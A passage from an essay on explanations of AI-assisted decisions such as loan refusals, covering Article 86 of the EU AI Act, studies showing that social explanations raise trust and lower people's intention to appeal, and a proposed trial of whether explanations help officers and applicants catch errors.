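If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a court or the supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This fits the difference between Anna and the auditor quite well. The formula would probably mean little to CK, but an expert could use it to check whether the agency's plain description was true.

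The GDPR provisions in the case concern decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a bank whose officers make the final decision might argue that the provisions don't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of the decisions that people make with AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person has a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

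The article has exceptions and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. For this reason, an AlgoSoc opinion piece written before the Act's adoption asked how much the article adds to the GDPR, but concluded that it could still be useful. The 2026 amendments did not change the article's wording but postponed duties for the high-risk systems it refers to, so courts may not settle what it requires for some time.

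The wording of Article 86 allows a weak explanation. The bank could tell Anna that a model had scored her, that an officer had agreed, and that her short employment and her debts were the main elements. All of this would be true, but she still wouldn't learn that the bank had counted a loan she no longer has. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. That is a better standard than clarity alone, because a regulator could test it by checking whether people with errors in their files find them.

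### More trust and fewer appeals

Social context can also persuade people who have no way to check it. In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues note that most passengers board a plane without knowing how it works, because they trust the institutions that regulate aviation. They tested whether statements about institutions and values could support trust in AI in the same way.

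In an online survey, 350 people in Britain saw advertisements that an AI system had supposedly chosen for them. Some read a technical explanation with a percentage for each factor. Others read a social explanation, which said that the data regulator had certified the system, that the company valued their privacy, or that it would keep their data for only 24 hours. Some of the social explanations also mentioned an earlier search. Participants then rated, from 0 to 5, their confidence in the system and how much they liked using it for decisions.

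After reading technical explanations, people who rated their own digital skills lowest trusted the system least, and those who rated them highest trusted it most. Trust varied less after social explanations, and adding a little technical detail to a social explanation raised trust. Average trust was only 2.32. Every group received an explanation, so the results can't show whether any explanation raised trust above its starting level.

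The comparison between the social statements is more worrying because the researchers found no significant difference between a regulator's certificate and a company's assurance that it valued privacy, although only the certificate would be evidence from outside the company. The ads were not tailored to the participants, so there was no performance for them to judge. Their trust therefore could not have depended on how well the system worked, as warranted trust must. Kroeger and colleagues warn that people may come to trust a system they would reject if they fully understood it.

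Trust of this kind could discourage people from defending themselves. The ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in Britain to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read about how the AI worked, a second read about how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

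| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

The researchers present this as a way for courts to strengthen trust and legitimacy. They found that explanations worked mainly by making people feel the court respected them. Courts should treat people with respect, and someone who understands a correct ruling may reasonably decide not to appeal. But the experiment, as the press release describes it, did not compare correct rulings with mistaken ones, so the fall in appeals could be good or bad.

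Suppose 100 people lose their cases and 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without an explanation, half of each group appeals, so there are 40 appeals against correct rulings and ten against wrong ones. If an explanation cuts the rate to 40 per cent in both groups, the court hears eight fewer appeals against correct rulings, but two more wrong rulings go unchallenged. A useful explanation would reduce appeals against correct rulings without reducing appeals against wrong ones. The experiment measured intentions in an imagined case, and even with explanations the average stayed above the midpoint of the scale, so the effect on real appeals may be smaller.

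Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, question whether distrust is a problem to solve. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may have good reasons to distrust an AI system that meets every formal standard. Drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that bases personhood on relationships, they recommend that developers work with communities over a long period and record whom they consulted and how they used the answers. They illustrate their principles with cases from healthcare and education. Long consultation might reveal questions that a designer would miss, but a friendly relationship with developers could also produce unwarranted trust, so someone would still have to test the system.

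### Costs, privacy and copied mistakes

Situated explanations take work to produce. At the made-up bank with a target of 40 applications a day, writing a two-minute comment on each would take 80 minutes, enough time to process more than six further applications. Asking for comments on a random tenth of decisions would cut this to eight minutes, but officers would then have fewer past cases to consult. One participant interviewed by Ehsan and colleagues said that oncologists had so little time that it was hard to get them to give a system any feedback. Officers would also be spending time on comments that mostly help the colleagues who read them later.

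Readers also have limited time. The mock pricing tool showed only three colleagues, and participants already worried about what would happen with more. A language model could summarise the comments, but it might leave out the one that mattered.

Most of the salespeople were happy for colleagues to see everything, but many people from healthcare and government had privacy concerns. A security analyst warned that some employers would use the record for surveillance. Showing job titles instead of names would help, but a reader could no longer call the colleague who knew the client. In a small branch, a job title and a date may identify the person anyway.

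It is harder to prevent users from copying their colleagues' decisions. Participants worried about groupthink and about deferring to senior people, and a personnel manager thought the danger especially serious in hiring. Lending has a further problem, because wrongly refusing a loan leaves no bad result in the record. If ten officers in a row accept a wrong recommendation to refuse, the eleventh sees that all ten agreed and no one defaulted, so the mistake looks like well-tested practice.

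A bank could reduce the problem by hiding colleagues' decisions until the officer has saved a first judgement. It could also show the results of random approvals next to the acceptances, and mark decisions that relate to an older version of the model. These precautions are plausible, but none of the studies of social context described here tested them.

### What a trial would have to measure

None of these studies of situated or social explanation measured error recovery. The case for situated explanations therefore rests on how well they match the way people ask questions, and on other experiments in which people did better when they had something to check.

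A bank could run a fairer test on old applications with known outcomes. It would randomly assign officers to see the recommendation alone, the recommendation with SHAP scores, the situated version without colleagues' decisions, or the situated version with them. Some recommendations would be wrong, including a few that colleagues had accepted. Comparing the last two groups would show whether seeing colleagues' decisions helps officers or mainly leads them to repeat their colleagues' mistakes.

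To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in error recovery from 30 to 45 per cent, such a trial would need each group to judge about 160 wrong recommendations. Twenty officers per group, judging eight each, would supply that number, though the bank should recruit more because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. It should also measure how often officers reject correct recommendations and how long they take to decide, since an explanation that made them suspicious of everything would also raise error recovery.

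Explanations for applicants need a separate trial. The bank could take volunteers' real files, insert an outdated debt into half of them, and send each person either the feature scores or an explanation like Anna's. If explanations like Anna's work, more people with the outdated debt should ask for a correction, and people with accurate files should not.
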